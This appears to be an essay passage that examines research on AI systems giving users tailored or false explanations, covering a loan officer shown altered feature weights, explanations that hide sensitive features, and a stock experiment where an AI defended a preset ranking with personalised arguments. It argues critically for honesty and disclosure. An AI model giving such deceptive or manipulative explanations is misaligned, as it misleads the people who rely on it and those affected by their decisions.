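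The false version could also stop her from catching an error. If it listed the weight of debt as 30% instead of 60%, a wrong figure for the applicant's debt would no longer seem to undermine the main reason for the rating.

Omissions can be just as misleading. Li and Yin cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who misled people into trusting a model by hiding sensitive features from its explanations. Selection is easier to defend when the system still shows every important factor, including those the officer never considers, such as the postcode.

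The stock experiment is a harder case, because the AI took its facts about the companies from the same material that participants could see. Its arguments could be good reasons to prefer a company even though they had not produced the ranking. Where the arguments came from might not matter to someone who could check the conclusion, as with a path through a maze, but participants could not check which ranking was best for them. They had to rely partly on the AI's judgement, and the AI was only defending a ranking the researchers had given it.

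The effect of tailoring also depends on whose goal it serves. The same behaviour model helped people in one of Li and Yin's experiments and misled them in another. A bank could use such a model to help its officers catch errors, while a software company could use it to raise the acceptance rate it advertises to customers. An investment firm could fit its arguments to a client's life to sell the stock that earns it the highest commission. Neither the officer nor the client could easily tell from the explanation which goal it served.

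A good goal doesn't fully justify a false explanation, because people use explanations for more than one decision. The officer might tell the refused applicant that his repayment history was the problem, and he might spend a year improving it when he should have been paying off debt. The officer would also misunderstand how the model works, which could mislead her about the next applicant.

False explanations may not be necessary to help people. Li and Yin's system first had to work out which decision was probably right, and it could have shown people that answer openly or warned them that the AI's prediction was doubtful. The experiment compared the altered explanations with LIME and SHAP but not with such a warning, so it doesn't show that secretly steering people works better than being honest with them.

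### What disclosure can and can't do

After Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment, 71.8% disagreed with its use in the high-stakes case. For that case, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept the adjustment for subjective decisions with lower stakes, but they expected disclosure there too, so their acceptance would not justify keeping it secret.

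Telling people that an explanation was tailored to them respects their wish to know, but may not stop it from influencing them. People who received tailored arguments about stocks noticed that the AI was using information about them and said they felt more influenced, yet they still moved closer to its ranking. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages remained persuasive after people learned that an AI had written them to suit their personality.

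These results leave open whether fuller disclosure would help. The investors knew that the AI was using their personal details, but the researchers told them only at the end that its ranking had nothing to do with them. If the investors had known before the conversation that the AI would defend a ranking picked in advance, they might have treated its arguments as a sales pitch.

Rahman and colleagues recommend that systems tell users which outcome the AI is promoting, whose interests it serves and how personal information changed the argument. They also suggest showing an unpersonalised version alongside the tailored one and letting users remove or correct the information the system uses. These proposals would give the officer much more information than a notice that reads "This explanation has been personalised", which would not show her the model's real weights.

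A bank could also use the officer's criteria without concealing the model's. The explanation might read, "You usually look at repayment history first. The model gave it a weight of 10%, and gave debt 60%." This would still be tailored to her, but she could see where her priorities differed from the model's weights. None of these experiments tested such an explanation. It might lower her trust in the rating, which would be appropriate if repayment history is the better guide for this applicant.
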